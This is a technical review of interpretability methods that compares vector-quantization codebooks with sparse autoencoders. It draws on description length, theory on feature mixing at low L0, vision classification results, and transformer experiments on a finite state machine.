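Using several small codebooks at once is an old way to avoid needing a separate code for every combination. Hinton and Zemel (1994), in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*, describe vector quantization as powerful because the choice of code can depend on the input in a very non-linear way, but weak because the resulting code is purely local. They proposed using several quantizers that each pick a winner, then adding their outputs together. With d quantizers of m codes each, there are m^d combinations. Each quantizer can affect the whole output, which grouped codebooks can't do, and the quantizers have no set order as residual codebooks do.

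Hinton and Zemel compared networks by description length, the number of bits needed to send an input to someone who already has the decoder. Some of these bits identify the winning codes, and the rest correct the errors in the rebuilt input. They trained their network on 200 small images of smooth curves. Each curve passed through five points at random heights, so it had four segments.

Four quantizers of six codes each needed 7 bits for the code and 18 for the errors, 25 in total. A single quantizer with the same number of codes, 24, needed 4 bits for the code and 36 for the errors, 40 in total. Each of the four quantizers learned to represent the height of one segment. Four quantizers trained separately on vertical slices of the image could not blend the segments smoothly, so they needed 5 bits more than the four trained together.

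The cooperating quantizers had 1,296 possible combinations. A single quantizer with that many codes would have had more than six codes per training image, far too many to learn from 200 examples. But the experiment's setup favoured cooperation, because the curves were made of parts that varied separately and the number of quantizers matched the number of segments, and neither condition is guaranteed to hold for real activations.

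### The description length of an activation

Thirty years later, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They treat the list of active latents as a message that explains an activation vector, and they prefer the shortest message that allows the vector to be rebuilt to a given accuracy. For a sparse autoencoder with D latents, of which L0 are active on average, they give an approximate upper bound:

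description length ≲ L0 (B + log₂ D)

Identifying each active latent in a dictionary of size D takes log₂ D bits, and encoding its strength takes another B bits. Reducing L0 means sending fewer latents, but keeping the same accuracy usually requires a larger dictionary, so each latent takes more bits to identify. The shortest description is therefore sparse, but not necessarily as sparse as possible. A codebook with k = 1 has L0 = 1 and B = 0, so its description takes log₂ D bits, the capacity of one selection.

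They illustrate the bound with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model whose activation vectors have 768 numbers, taking B to be 7 bits:

| Way of sending one activation | Calculation | Published bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder with 25,000 latents, 65 active | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| The activation vector itself | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible input | 7 × 128 × 15.6 | 13,993 |

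The last row is the extreme case, in which only one code wins. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and the autoencoder was trained on sequences of 128 tokens, so there are 50,257¹²⁸ possible sequences. Identifying one of them takes about 1,999 bits (128 × 15.617).

Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the sparse autoencoder captures only 93% of the variance while the other two methods lose nothing. The last figure also multiplies the 1,999 bits by B, but the formula adds B, which gives about 2,006 bits. The corrected message is still longer than the sparse autoencoder's, but it is shorter than the activation vector itself rather than more than twice as long.

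Neither version of the figure includes the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out because its size is fixed, while the total length of the messages grows with the amount of data. This is reasonable for a dictionary of 25,000 latents, but one with an entry for every activation also grows with the data. The main problem with the single-winner extreme is this impossibly large dictionary, since the message is comparatively short.

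Fel and colleagues use a fuller description length, which adds up the bits for identifying the active units, their strengths, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. They used it on activations from the vision model DINOv3 to compare ordinary sparse autoencoders with ones whose latents switch on together in blocks, so that one label identifies a whole block. Identifying eight active blocks among 10,000, each with four latents, takes 91 bits, while identifying the same 32 latents individually among 40,000 would take 372. Blocks of two to four latents gave the shortest descriptions. This suggests that a single winner can save bits if it can vary in several directions, though each activation still needed several blocks.

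### When "A and B" deserves its own code

Counting active latents and counting bits can favour different dictionaries. Ayonrinde and colleagues show this with two features, A and B, each either present or absent. One sparse autoencoder has one latent for each feature, so both latents are active when both features are present. Another has three latents, for A alone, B alone, and A and B together, so at most one is active at a time. The two autoencoders reconstruct the input equally well.

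The version with three latents always has a lower L0, because it uses one latent where the other uses two. A researcher who simply minimises L0 will therefore always end up with a dedicated latent for the combination. Description length doesn't always favour it. If H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p, the two-latent version costs

H(p_A) + H(p_B)

and the three-latent version costs

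H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB)

where p_AB is the probability that both features are present. The table works this out for features that are each present on 10% of inputs. The last column adds a codebook with one winner and four codes, for neither feature, A alone, B alone and both.

| A and B occur together on | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents | Bits, one code out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
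| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 5% of inputs | 0.938 | 0.859 | 0.848 |

The extra latent makes the description longer when the features are independent and shorter when half of A's appearances coincide with B. It breaks even when A and B occur together in about 2.5% of inputs, or a quarter of A's appearances.

The last column shows that this argument doesn't apply directly to codebooks. The calculation penalises the three-latent version by sending each latent separately, as if they were independent, although only one can be active. Ayonrinde and colleagues do this because they think people should be able to understand each latent without knowing the state of the others. But a codebook sends one index, and its average length is never greater than that of the two separate latents. Message length alone is therefore never a reason to avoid a code for a combination. The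 drawback is again the size of the codebook, which needs four entries for two features and 2ⁿ for n.

In a dictionary of fixed size, a latent for a combination of features must replace another latent. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) analyse this case in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, using the number of active latents and the squared error as measures. One of their examples has three features but only two latents, so feature A has no latent of its own. Replacing the latent for B with one for "A and B" then reduces the error if B appears with A more often than without it.

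This depends on how often the features occur together, and they need not be correlated. If A and B are independent and each is present 60% of the time, they occur together on 36% of inputs, while B occurs without A on only 24%, so the mixed latent wins. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that polysemantic latents can be the best response to the data rather than a failure of training. Their exact conditions assume yes-or-no features with directions at right angles, and real activations may not meet those assumptions. The next section covers a related theorem about sparse autoencoders with too few active latents.

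### Whole digits or strokes

Ayonrinde and colleagues also tested description length on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained sparse autoencoders with different numbers of latents and different values of L0, all to about the same reconstruction error, and calculated the description length of each.

With few latents and high L0, the latents looked like small fragments of digits, and the descriptions were long because they had to include many strengths. With many latents and very low L0, the latents looked almost like whole digits from the dataset, and the descriptions were long because identifying each latent took more bits. The shortest descriptions were between these extremes, where the latents looked like pen strokes that could be part of several digits.

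The sparse end of this range is closest to a single-winner codebook, whose codes also have to stand for whole inputs. Ayonrinde and colleagues prefer the strokes because they can be reused and combined. However, the team judged the latents by eye and did not test whether people understood strokes better. A latent that looks like a whole 7 is easy to interpret, and it might well have a higher purity for the digit classes than a stroke that also appears in 1s and 9s. But it doesn't show what a 7 has in common with other digits.

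### Hard and soft assignment in image classification

Computer vision researchers ran into the limits of single winners years before anyone used codebooks to interpret language models. They commonly cut images into small patches, used k-means to assign each patch to one cluster, and described each image by how often each cluster occurred. *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Lee and Ng, 2011) compared this hard assignment with a softer one that used the same clusters.

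In hard assignment, the nearest cluster centre outputs 1 and all others output 0. In the soft version, which they called the triangle encoding, each centre outputs

max(0, average distance to all centres − distance to this centre)

For a patch at distances 1, 2, 3 and 6 from four centres, the average distance is 3, and the outputs are 2, 1, 0 and 0. Roughly half the centres are active for any patch, and the closest ones are the most active.

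With 1,600 centres and a simple linear classifier, hard assignment reached 68.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the triangle encoding reached 77.9%. On NORB, a set of pictures of toys, they reached 96.9% and 97.0%. The accuracy lost by keeping a single winner therefore depended heavily on the task. Hard assignment chose one winner for each of many overlapping patches, and the system added up the results within each quarter of the image, so the classifier received counts from hundreds of selections per image.

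In a follow-up, *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, Coates and Ng (2011) separated the effect of the codebook from that of the selection rule. They trained a dictionary with one winner per patch, then changed only how they used it to encode images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.4% with one winner, 76.0% with up to ten, and 78.9% when every unit above a threshold stayed active. The single winner kept its activation strength, so the gap can't be explained by a codebook discarding that strength. Even a dictionary of random image patches, with no learning, reached 78.1% with the threshold. The codes learned under strict competition were good enough, and most of the loss came from using only one at a time.

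*Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding* (Denil and de Freitas, 2012) later showed that the soft encodings approximately solve a sparse coding problem with no negative weights, which gives a mathematical reason for their success. Sparse coding describes an input as a weighted sum of a few dictionary entries, as a sparse autoencoder does.

These systems had a single layer of features and are long out of date. In current image models, the encoder can learn to work with its codebook, and researchers have recovered much of the lost performance by selecting several codes for each patch. The *Kelix Technical Report* (OneRec Team, Kuaishou, 2026) makes the argument from capacity. One code from a codebook of 65,536 carries at most 16 bits, while the vector of 1,024 numbers it replaces takes up about 16,000. The team divided the same number of codes into eight codebooks of 8,192 and selected one from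 each, which raised the limit to 104 bits.

Kelix scored 86.7 on OCRBench, which tests how well models read text in images. The best earlier model of similar size with discrete codes scored 70.4, and a model with continuous vectors scored 86.4. The models also differed in their training data and design, so the extra codes may not explain the whole gain. Still, 104 bits is less than 1% of the original vector, so most of those 16,000 bits were evidently not needed for the task. *dNaViT*, which also uses grouped codebooks, matched or exceeded specialised systems on a range of image tasks.

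The extra capacity comes from combining codes, so each code carries a smaller share of the description. Reading one of Kelix's codes alone reveals at most 13 of the 104 bits that represent an image patch.

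## Theory: when a single code must stand for several features

A codebook's capacity limits how many activations it can distinguish, but doesn't determine what each code contains. If an activation has several features and only one code can win, that code has to approximate all of them. For codes trained to minimise squared error, a short calculation gives what each code contains.

### The average of a cell

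Let x₁, …, xₙ be the activation vectors in the cell of a code c, and let x̄ be their average. Their total squared error is

Σ‖xᵢ − c‖² = Σ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² + n‖x̄ − c‖²

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c = x̄. The best code for a cell is therefore the average of the activations in it. Now suppose that each activation is a sum of feature directions f₁, f₂ and so on, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, which is zero when the feature is absent. Averaging these sums gives

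c = m̄₁f₁ + m̄₂f₂ + …

where m̄₁ is the average strength of the first feature over the whole cell, zeros included. The code contains every feature that occurs in its cell, in proportion to its average strength there.

Take 100 photographs and three correlated features, sea, sand and boat. Each has its own axis and a strength of 1 when present.

| Features present | Photographs | Activation | Winning code |
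|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | (0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Sand | 10 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Sea | 10 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Sea, sand | 20 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Sea, boat | 10 | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| Sea, sand, boat | 10 | (1, 1, 1) | 2 |

With two codes, dividing the photographs by whether they show the sea gives the smallest possible error. Code 1 is then (0, 0.2, 0), code 2 is (1, 0.6, 0.4), and the total squared error is 32. Two pure codes, (0, 0, 0) for nothing and (1, 0, 0) for the sea, would give an error of 60.

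Code 2 wins on every photograph that shows the sea and on no others, so it detects the sea reliably. But its output also includes 0.6 of sand and 0.4 of a boat each time, even for the ten photographs with neither. A later layer that measures sand therefore gets the same value for every photograph of the sea. Forcing code 2 on to steer a model towards the sea would also push it towards sand and boats.

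Some of this mixing is harmless. Sand appears in 40% of all the photographs, so a code whose cell had nothing to do with sand would still contain about 0.4 of it. Subtracting the overall average, (0.5, 0.4, 0.2), leaves what distinguishes the codes, which is (0.5, 0.2, 0.2) for code 2 and (−0.5, −0.2, −0.2) for code 1. A feature that is rarer in a cell than in the photographs overall therefore has a negative value.

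Six codes could match all the photographs exactly. That would remove the blurring, but only two of the six would stand for a single feature. Three would stand for combinations of features and one for no features.

The calculation is exact only when squared error alone determines the codes. In the language models of Tamkin and colleagues, next-token prediction error also shapes the codes, and when k is above 1, each code must work as part of a sum, so averaging is only one of several influences.

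### Sparse autoencoders with too few winners

Sparse autoencoders come under similar pressure when their L0, the average number of latents active at once, is too low. They are closely related to vector quantization, which *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2014) describes as an extreme case of dictionary learning where each input uses one dictionary entry with a coefficient fixed at 1. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied autoencoders whose coefficients can vary but whose L0 is too low. They generated artificial activations from known features at right angles to each other, so they could compare the latents with those features. They also knew the average number of features present at once, which they call the true L0.

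Their smaller model had five features in 20 dimensions. Each was present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. L0 can be fractional because their autoencoders fix the total number of active latents in a batch and let the number vary between inputs. The latents for the last four features each gained a positive component of the first feature, but no component of one another. With negative correlations, the added component was negative, and with no correlation, the latents did not mix features. When L0 fell below 1.7, the latents bore almost no resemblance to the features.

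The larger model had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 again learned the correct features. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the correct features had an error of 4.88, so training to reduce the error favours the wrong dictionary. At an L0 of 1, the setting closest to a single-winner codebook, the trained autoencoder also had the lower error, and its latents looked little like the true features.

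Raising L0 later did not fully repair the damage. An autoencoder whose L0 rose gradually from 2 to 11 kept many incorrect latents, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct features. Coates and Ng's dictionary, learned with one winner per patch, did work well once more units could be active, but they measured classification accuracy. A classifier can combine many mixed units, so it doesn't need any of them to have a single meaning.

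Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also looked for a suitable L0 in two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In the artificial data, the directions of the latents became more alike when L0 was wrong. In the language models, their similarity jumped once L0 fell below about 200, and the latents detected labelled concepts best near that value. The similarity measure is better for ruling out values that are far too low than for finding the exact optimum. Even so, a single winning code at these layers would have to represent what about 200 latents represent together.

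### Why the correct dictionary is unstable

An appendix to *Sparse but Wrong* proves that the pressure to mix features is not limited to these simulations. The proof assumes features at right angles, one latent per feature, and no constant offset. The autoencoder uses the same directions to measure strengths and to rebuild the input, and it keeps only the k strongest latents, with their strengths unchanged.

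Start with the correct dictionary, and suppose that on some inputs the latent for feature i wins while feature j is present but its latent loses. Now turn the winning latent slightly towards feature j, from fᵢ to fᵢ + εfⱼ, rescaled to length 1. At ε = 0, the average error changes at the rate

−2 × P × E[mᵢmⱼ]

where P is the probability of such an input and E[mᵢmⱼ] is the average product of the two strengths on these inputs. Both are positive, so the error falls. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum, and gradient descent will move away from it.

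With both strengths equal to 1 and ε = 0.1, the error on an input that contains both features but is assigned feature i's code falls from 1 to about 0.80, while the error on an input with feature i alone rises from 0 to about 0.01. The decrease is proportional to ε and the increase to ε², so a small enough tilt always lowers the average error, however rarely the two features occur together.

An earlier theorem in the same appendix covers the case of two features when only one latent can be active. In its worked example, the first feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs and with the second on another 40%, and the rest have neither. With a separate latent for each feature, the average error is 0.4. Turning the first latent into a 60:40 mixture of the two features reduces the error to 0.154. A dictionary with one latent for the first feature and one for the two together would have no error, because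 the second feature never occurs alone.

The theorems explain only positive mixing. Feature strengths are never negative, so E[mᵢmⱼ] is positive even for features that seldom occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that anti-correlated features reverse the direction of the tilt, but this doesn't follow from the proof, and the evidence for negative mixing comes from the simulations. The proof and the simulations may differ because the trained autoencoders had an offset, which can absorb each feature's average strength and leave the latents to represent departures from it. The codes for the photographs had the same pattern of positive and negative amounts once the overall average was subtracted.

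### What carries over to codes

The main conclusion also applies to codes, and for codes it doesn't require features at right angles or a particular number of codes. The squared error pulls a code towards the average of the vectors in its cell, so a code that represents only one feature will not stay that way if other features regularly occur in the cell.

The errors of 2.73 and 4.88 are specific to autoencoders, and raising L0 may not work as well for codes. With the right L0, an autoencoder can recover the features because each latent's strength adjusts to the input. A layer that adds k codes of fixed size would still make errors whenever the features' strengths varied, and it would have to use k codes even on inputs with fewer than k features.

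The theorems assume one latent per feature, but a codebook can have many more codes than features. Some codes can then match particular combinations of features exactly, as the six codes did for the photographs.

The theorems also treat the activations as fixed, but a network trained with codebooks can change its activations to suit them. For example, it might spread features over different attention heads so that each codebook has fewer features to represent at once. The theorems don't establish how much a real network will do this.

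### Is "red circle" one meaning or two?

Suppose a codebook has enough codes for combinations, and one of them wins on every red circle and on nothing else. Its precision is 100% for both "red" and "circle", and anyone looking at its inputs could describe them in two words. A code that won on both red circles and blue squares would have two meanings by any definition, and the next section describes a trained network whose codes merge unrelated states in this way. It is less clear whether the code for red circles has one meaning or two. Everyday language doesn't help much, since "greyhound" could be a single concept or "dog" plus several properties. The number of bits doesn't help much either, because it depends on how often the features occur together.

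*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, considers a model that represents red and blue squares and circles, and whose later layers use colour and shape separately. The post argues that a sparse autoencoder with four latents would learn one latent for each combination of colour and shape, because one active latent is sparser than two. Those latents would describe the activations correctly, but they would not be the variables the model uses in its computation. A codebook with k = 1 would also need one code for each combination, because only one code can be active at a time.

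The gap is wider in a thought experiment from an online discussion of sparse autoencoders. Imagine a model that draws animals on request. Its first half turns the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its second half draws the animal using only those numbers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the second half might well find latents for giraffes and elephants, and a larger one might find a latent for fat giraffes. But the second half doesn't use the concept of a giraffe. If someone set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, it would draw one, even if the training data contained no unicorns.

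The reply is that a dictionary has a finite size and must cover the many different things a language model does, roughly one at a time. Covering the animals takes fifty latents for attributes or a thousand for individual animals, so a limited size favours learning the attributes. This is a fair defence of sparse autoencoders, but it depends on using many latents at once. A single-winner codebook with too few codes would have to put similar animals in the same cell and average them.

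A network could also use both descriptions. One part might look up facts about elephants, while another might use any animal's furriness to answer questions about allergies. A list of only animals or only attributes would describe just part of the computation.

### Experiments and replies

In small experiments, sparse autoencoders do learn combinations of features. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) used inputs with one feature from each of two pairs, such as one of two colours and one of two shapes. A tiny network compressed each input to two numbers, and autoencoders trained on those numbers mostly learned the combinations. Even when 75% of inputs contained only one feature, the autoencoders did not reliably find the separate features.

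Whether the autoencoders failed is partly a matter of definition. In the first dataset, the two features in an input always had the same strength, so the data contained only four directions, one for each combination. In the comments on *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a reader worked through the mathematics, and Anders agreed that the combinations were the real features of that dataset. However, the autoencoders found combinations even more cleanly in a second dataset, where the strengths varied independently. One commenter considered learning the combinations a success, but Anders counts it as a failure because researchers want to use autoencoders to find the features that underlie the data.

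Two pairs of features are also a special case, because there are as many combinations as features. In the comments on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, the Apollo researchers consider two groups of nine features, with an average of three active in each. A dictionary with a latent for every pairing across the groups would have 81 latents, with nine active at a time. A dictionary of separate features would have only 18, with six active, so a well-tuned autoencoder should learn the separate features. If exactly three features were active in each group, a codebook that selects a single code would need 84 × 84 = 7,056 codes to represent every combination.

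Another commenter argued that a dictionary of combinations is still useful, because a researcher may be able to work out the model's own features from its later computation. The Apollo researchers replied that the same defence would apply to individual neurons, which also contain all the information in some form. They regard finding the form that matches the computation as the whole task. The commenter answered that the choice between "red square" and "red" plus "square" doesn't matter, because a network doesn't use human concepts and interpretability means translating its variables into ours. On this view, anyone who wants to know how redness affects later layers can combine the effects of red squares and red circles.

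The commenter's method seems practical for a codebook with few combinations, and the code vectors can help. If the step from "red circle" to "blue circle" equals the step from "red square" to "blue square", the codebook has a consistent direction for colour even though no code stands for colour alone. The Apollo researchers point out that activations can contain such structure without the model using it. To test whether the model uses it, someone could add the colour step to the code for a red triangle and check whether the model then treats the triangle as blue.

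### Features as points and as directions

Sparse autoencoders also differ from codebooks in that a latent's strength can vary. A latent therefore covers a whole direction in activation space, while a code is a single point. *Dictionary learning of sound speed profiles* (2016) compares codes with dictionary entries that have free coefficients, dividing the same cloud of random points among five of each. The codes divide the cloud into patches, while the dictionary entries divide it into wedges that meet at the origin.

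It is unclear how well language models fit either picture. *StefanHex's Shortform* reports a weekend experiment in which k-means clusters explained 72–87% of the variance in activations, about as much as basic sparse autoencoders but less than better ones. StefanHex takes the result as evidence neither for nor against sparse autoencoders. Some features fit neither picture well. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) describes features that need more than one dimension, such as a circle for the days of the week. Seven codes could mark the seven days, but only the positions of their vectors would show that Sunday is next to Monday.

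Researchers initially hoped that a latent's strength would indicate something like intensity or confidence, according to Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry*. Tamkin and colleagues object that it is hard to know which. If a latent for negative reviews has a strength of 0.52, the review might be mildly negative, or the network might have low confidence. It is also unclear whether the feature counts as present at all. A code avoids these questions because it is either selected or not.

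Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a network could represent degrees of a feature by using several codes at once, codes at neighbouring positions, or a different code for each level. They also see the good performance of their language models as a sign that the networks can do this well enough.

Their rule of selecting codes by cosine similarity makes it harder to have a code for each level. Cosine similarity ignores length, so if an activation contains a single feature and only its strength changes, the same code keeps winning. Levels can have separate codes only if something else in the activation, such as a constant offset, makes its direction change with the feature's strength. A layer that picks the nearest code by distance, like the VQ-VAE's, doesn't have this problem.

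In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) find a related limit in top-k sparse autoencoders, which also separate concepts by angle. They argue that every type of autoencoder assumes a particular geometry and tends to miss concepts that don't fit it. For instance, a fixed k suits concepts that all take up the same number of dimensions. A codebook layer with a fixed k makes a similar assumption.

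Tamkin and colleagues also object that one direction can hold two features. Positive values could stand for one and negative values for the other, and later layers could separate them with weights of 1 and −1. This is more of a problem for raw directions than for sparse autoencoders, which would need two latents because a latent's strength can't be negative. But the earlier softmax example, in which low, medium and high strengths mean different things, does apply to a single latent.

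Tamkin and colleagues say that a point, by contrast, can hold only one bit, which marks whether some feature is present. A code is indeed only on or off, but its vector can still contain several features. In the photograph example, a later layer could read sea, sand and boat from code 2, each along its own direction. To keep features from sharing a code, Tamkin and colleagues suggest a larger codebook or a k that varies with the input, though they are unsure whether either would solve the problem. They are less worried about features spread over combinations of codes, because they think selection by cosine similarity is too simple to allow very complex combinations and autoencoders face the same risk.

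Their last objection, about information hidden in weak activations, concerns autoencoders that penalise the total strength of the latents. This penalty can leave many latents slightly active. Top-k sparse autoencoders, like codebooks, set everything they don't select to exactly zero, so no information can pass through the unselected latents or codes. A top-k autoencoder can still carry extra information in the strengths of its selected latents.

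Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, removed those strengths by training top-k networks in which every winning latent outputs 1, much like a codebook layer that adds k codes. Most of their tests used transcoders, which predict the output of an MLP block from its input. A language model described each latent, and they scored each description by how well it predicted where the latent was active.

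Quirke and colleagues found that when every latent counted equally, on-off latents scored as well as graded ones or better on interpretability, at every layer and every k they tried. One graded latent shows why, since it responded to documentation inside Python code at high strengths but to all sorts of text at low strengths. But on-off latents were worse for the language model's predictions, and their advantage in interpretability disappeared when latents counted in proportion to how often they were active. Some on-off latents were active on more than half of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning, while no graded latent was active on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information from weak activations had moved into these frequent latents.

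They also tried dividing the latents into 32 groups with one on-off winner each, which is close to adding the outputs of 32 single-winner codebooks. When they tested how well small sets of latents could detect labelled concepts, the grouped version scored 0.4 to 7.2 points higher than fine-tuned graded latents at all four layers. This suggests that the latents did not need graded strengths, at least for detecting concepts.

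## Controlled experiments: data whose features are known in advance

Researchers need data whose features they already know to find out what codes represent when a network can adapt its activations to them. Tamkin and colleagues built such a dataset, and their experiment comes closest to testing a true single winner inside a transformer.

### One state at a time

The dataset comes from a finite state machine, a system that is always in one of a fixed set of states, here 100 states numbered 00 to 99. Tamkin and colleagues picked 10 successors for each state at random, and the machine moves to each of them with probability 0.1. The model reads the resulting sequences one digit at a time, so the path 18, 00, 39 becomes 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To continue a sequence correctly, the model has to combine pairs of digits into states, find a permitted successor and write it as digits.

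The model is a transformer with four layers, each with four attention heads and a width of 128. The table compares it with versions that have codebooks.

| Where the codebooks are | k | Codes per codebook | Next-digit accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | – | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 2,000 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 1 | 10,000 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
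| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 4 | 2,000 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 16 | 20,000 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 128 | 20,000 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

Because the successors are random, even a perfect model would predict fewer than half of the digits correctly, so next-digit accuracy can vary only a little. The last column is more informative because it gives the share of steps in the model's own sequences that follow the machine's rules. A model that picked states at random would score about 10%. Allowing only one winning code per attention head barely hurt performance, but the MLP blocks in that version still pass on ordinary continuous vectors. With one winner in every head and every MLP block, the share of steps that broke the rules rose from 3% to 36%.

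A larger k recovered most of the loss, but codebook size changed along with k, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of letting more codes win. At k = 128, the layer sums as many codes as it has neurons, so little competition remains.

Capacity alone doesn't explain the loss at k = 1. The most the model needs to know at any position is the current state and the first digit of the next one. There are 686 such pairs in this machine, so identifying one takes 9.4 bits, while a single code out of 10,000 can carry 13.3. The trouble may lie in training, since even the successful attention-only version depended heavily on how Tamkin and colleagues trained it:

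| Training of the attention-only version | Valid transitions |
|---|---|
| Start from a trained model, then train everything | 96.39% |
| Start from random weights, then train everything | 52.35% |
| Freeze the trained model, train the codebooks to predict the next digit | 58.48% |
| Freeze the trained model, train the codebooks to copy its activations | 43.44% |

The settings were not tuned for each variant, so the gaps may be somewhat exaggerated. Still, the same kind of bottleneck did far more damage when the activations could not change. The network evidently adapts to its codebooks, and the theory of codes fitted to fixed activations describes the last row better than the first.

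### What the codes stood for

Tamkin and colleagues looked for meanings in the k = 1 model with codebooks everywhere, which has 20 codebooks of 10,000 codes each. Only about 7% of these codes ever won on 10,240 test sequences.

| Layer | Head 0 | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | MLP block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 45 | 41 | 49 | 11 |
| 1 | 293 | 367 | 657 | 460 | 1,027 |
| 2 | 1,482 | 3,071 | 1,103 | 1,499 | 943 |
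| 3 | 690 | 282 | 315 | 1,233 | 247 |

The MLP codes in layer 0 respond to single digits, but many in layers 1 to 3 are state codes, which win on the second digit of one particular state. For example, code 2543 in layer 2 wins on the 0 of 40. Others are state-plus-digit codes, which win on a particular digit after a particular state. The same MLP block therefore holds different information depending on whether it is processing the first or second digit of a state.

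Some codes in the attention heads were less tidy, responding to all states that begin with the same digit, such as 51, 52 and 53, although these states have nothing else in common. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that later layers may use such codes to compute the full state, or that the codes may be useless leftovers. The researchers found no pattern in other codes.

A state-plus-digit code stands for a combination, like a code for "red circle". But with 10,000 codes available, there are enough for each of the 686 combinations to have its own, even if only one code can win at a time.

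Tamkin and colleagues measured how well the state codes matched their states by using each code as a detector for its state. The codes' precision averaged 97.1%. For each code, they also searched for the neuron with the highest precision, setting its threshold so that it caught the same share of the state's appearances as the code did. The best neurons averaged 70.5%. The difference is large, but the comparison covers only codes that the researchers had already picked out as state codes. Individual neurons are also a weak baseline because of superposition, and a sparse autoencoder would have been a stronger one.

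Purity here means the share of codes that win on only one state, or on only one combination of state and digit. Tamkin and colleagues measured it on the first two or three digits of sequences and report that it is very high in the first layer and declines in later ones. By "first layer" they probably mean layer 1, the first with state codes, since a layer 0 code for the digit 1 wins in many states.

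### When two states share a code

Some merging was unavoidable by the last layer, because its MLP codebook used 247 codes, too few to give separate codes to 100 states and 686 state-plus-digit pairs. Tamkin and colleagues found that the model's next-digit distributions were much more similar for inputs with the same code than for random pairs of inputs. They suggest that the later layers shift from identifying the state to predicting the next digit. Because the states that shared a code led to similar predictions, such a code is less clearly polysemantic than one shared by red circles and blue squares.

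The structure of the machine makes this plausible. Its 1,000 possible transitions are spread over the 686 pairs of a state and a following digit. At least 372 of these pairs must leave only one possible next digit, because otherwise there would be more than 1,000 transitions. Suppose that 59 is the only successor of 40 that begins with a 5, and 29 is the only successor of 73 that begins with a 2. The next digit after both "40, 5" and "73, 2" must then be 9, so the last layer can predict it without distinguishing the two contexts.

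Whether the shared code has one meaning then depends on whether we judge it by its inputs or by its effect. The inputs on which it wins look like unrelated states, but its effect shows that it encodes "9 comes next". This is a real property of the input, and the network uses it, so the code can reasonably count as monosemantic. Low purity in a late layer may therefore mean only that the labels describe the input while the codes describe the output.

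This defence works only when the predictions are the same, and the merged inputs had similar but not necessarily identical distributions. A code that covers two states with slightly different successors will lose the difference between them. The model would then sometimes produce forbidden successors, which may account for part of the 36%.

### Swapping one state for another

To test whether the codes affect the output, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the winning code with one that belongs to another state and ran the rest of the network. They compared its next-digit prediction with the correct one for the new state using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. They averaged the divergence over 500 random transitions and scaled it so that its value without a swap was 1.

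Swapping the state codes in the MLP blocks moved the prediction almost all the way to the new state's own prediction. With state-plus-digit codes, the two were nearly indistinguishable. Swapping the code in just one MLP block, or the codes in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect. The model therefore keeps a copy of the state in several MLP blocks. Although each codebook has a single winning code, changing the state requires changing the winners in all of those blocks.

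The swap test can't settle the question about merged codes because it checks only the next digit. A code for "9 comes next" would pass as easily as a code for a specific state and digit.

### When several features vary at once

The machine is in only one state at a time, which is close to the ideal case for a single winner. A sentence, by contrast, has a topic, a tense, a tone and a grammatical structure all at once. For natural language, Tamkin and colleagues mostly analysed models with eight winners per codebook.

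*Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) tested a single-winner codebook on richer inputs in a small video experiment. Liu trained eight codes on the outputs of a frozen video encoder, V-JEPA 2, then compared categories of action chosen to differ mainly in grip angle, object shape or the timing of the movement. Both sides of each comparison used the same codes in somewhat different proportions. Knowing the code gave between 0.036 and 0.117 bits of information about the category, where a perfect indicator of a two-way choice could give up to 1 bit. The codebook had only eight codes, five of them in use, so each had to cover a lot. A larger codebook might separate the actions better.

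Disentanglement research aims to train networks that give each underlying factor of an image its own part of the representation, without seeing labels for the factors. Researchers test this on images made from known factors. Shapes3D shows an object in a room and varies six things: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, type and angle. MPI3D is harder because it uses photographs of a real robot arm.

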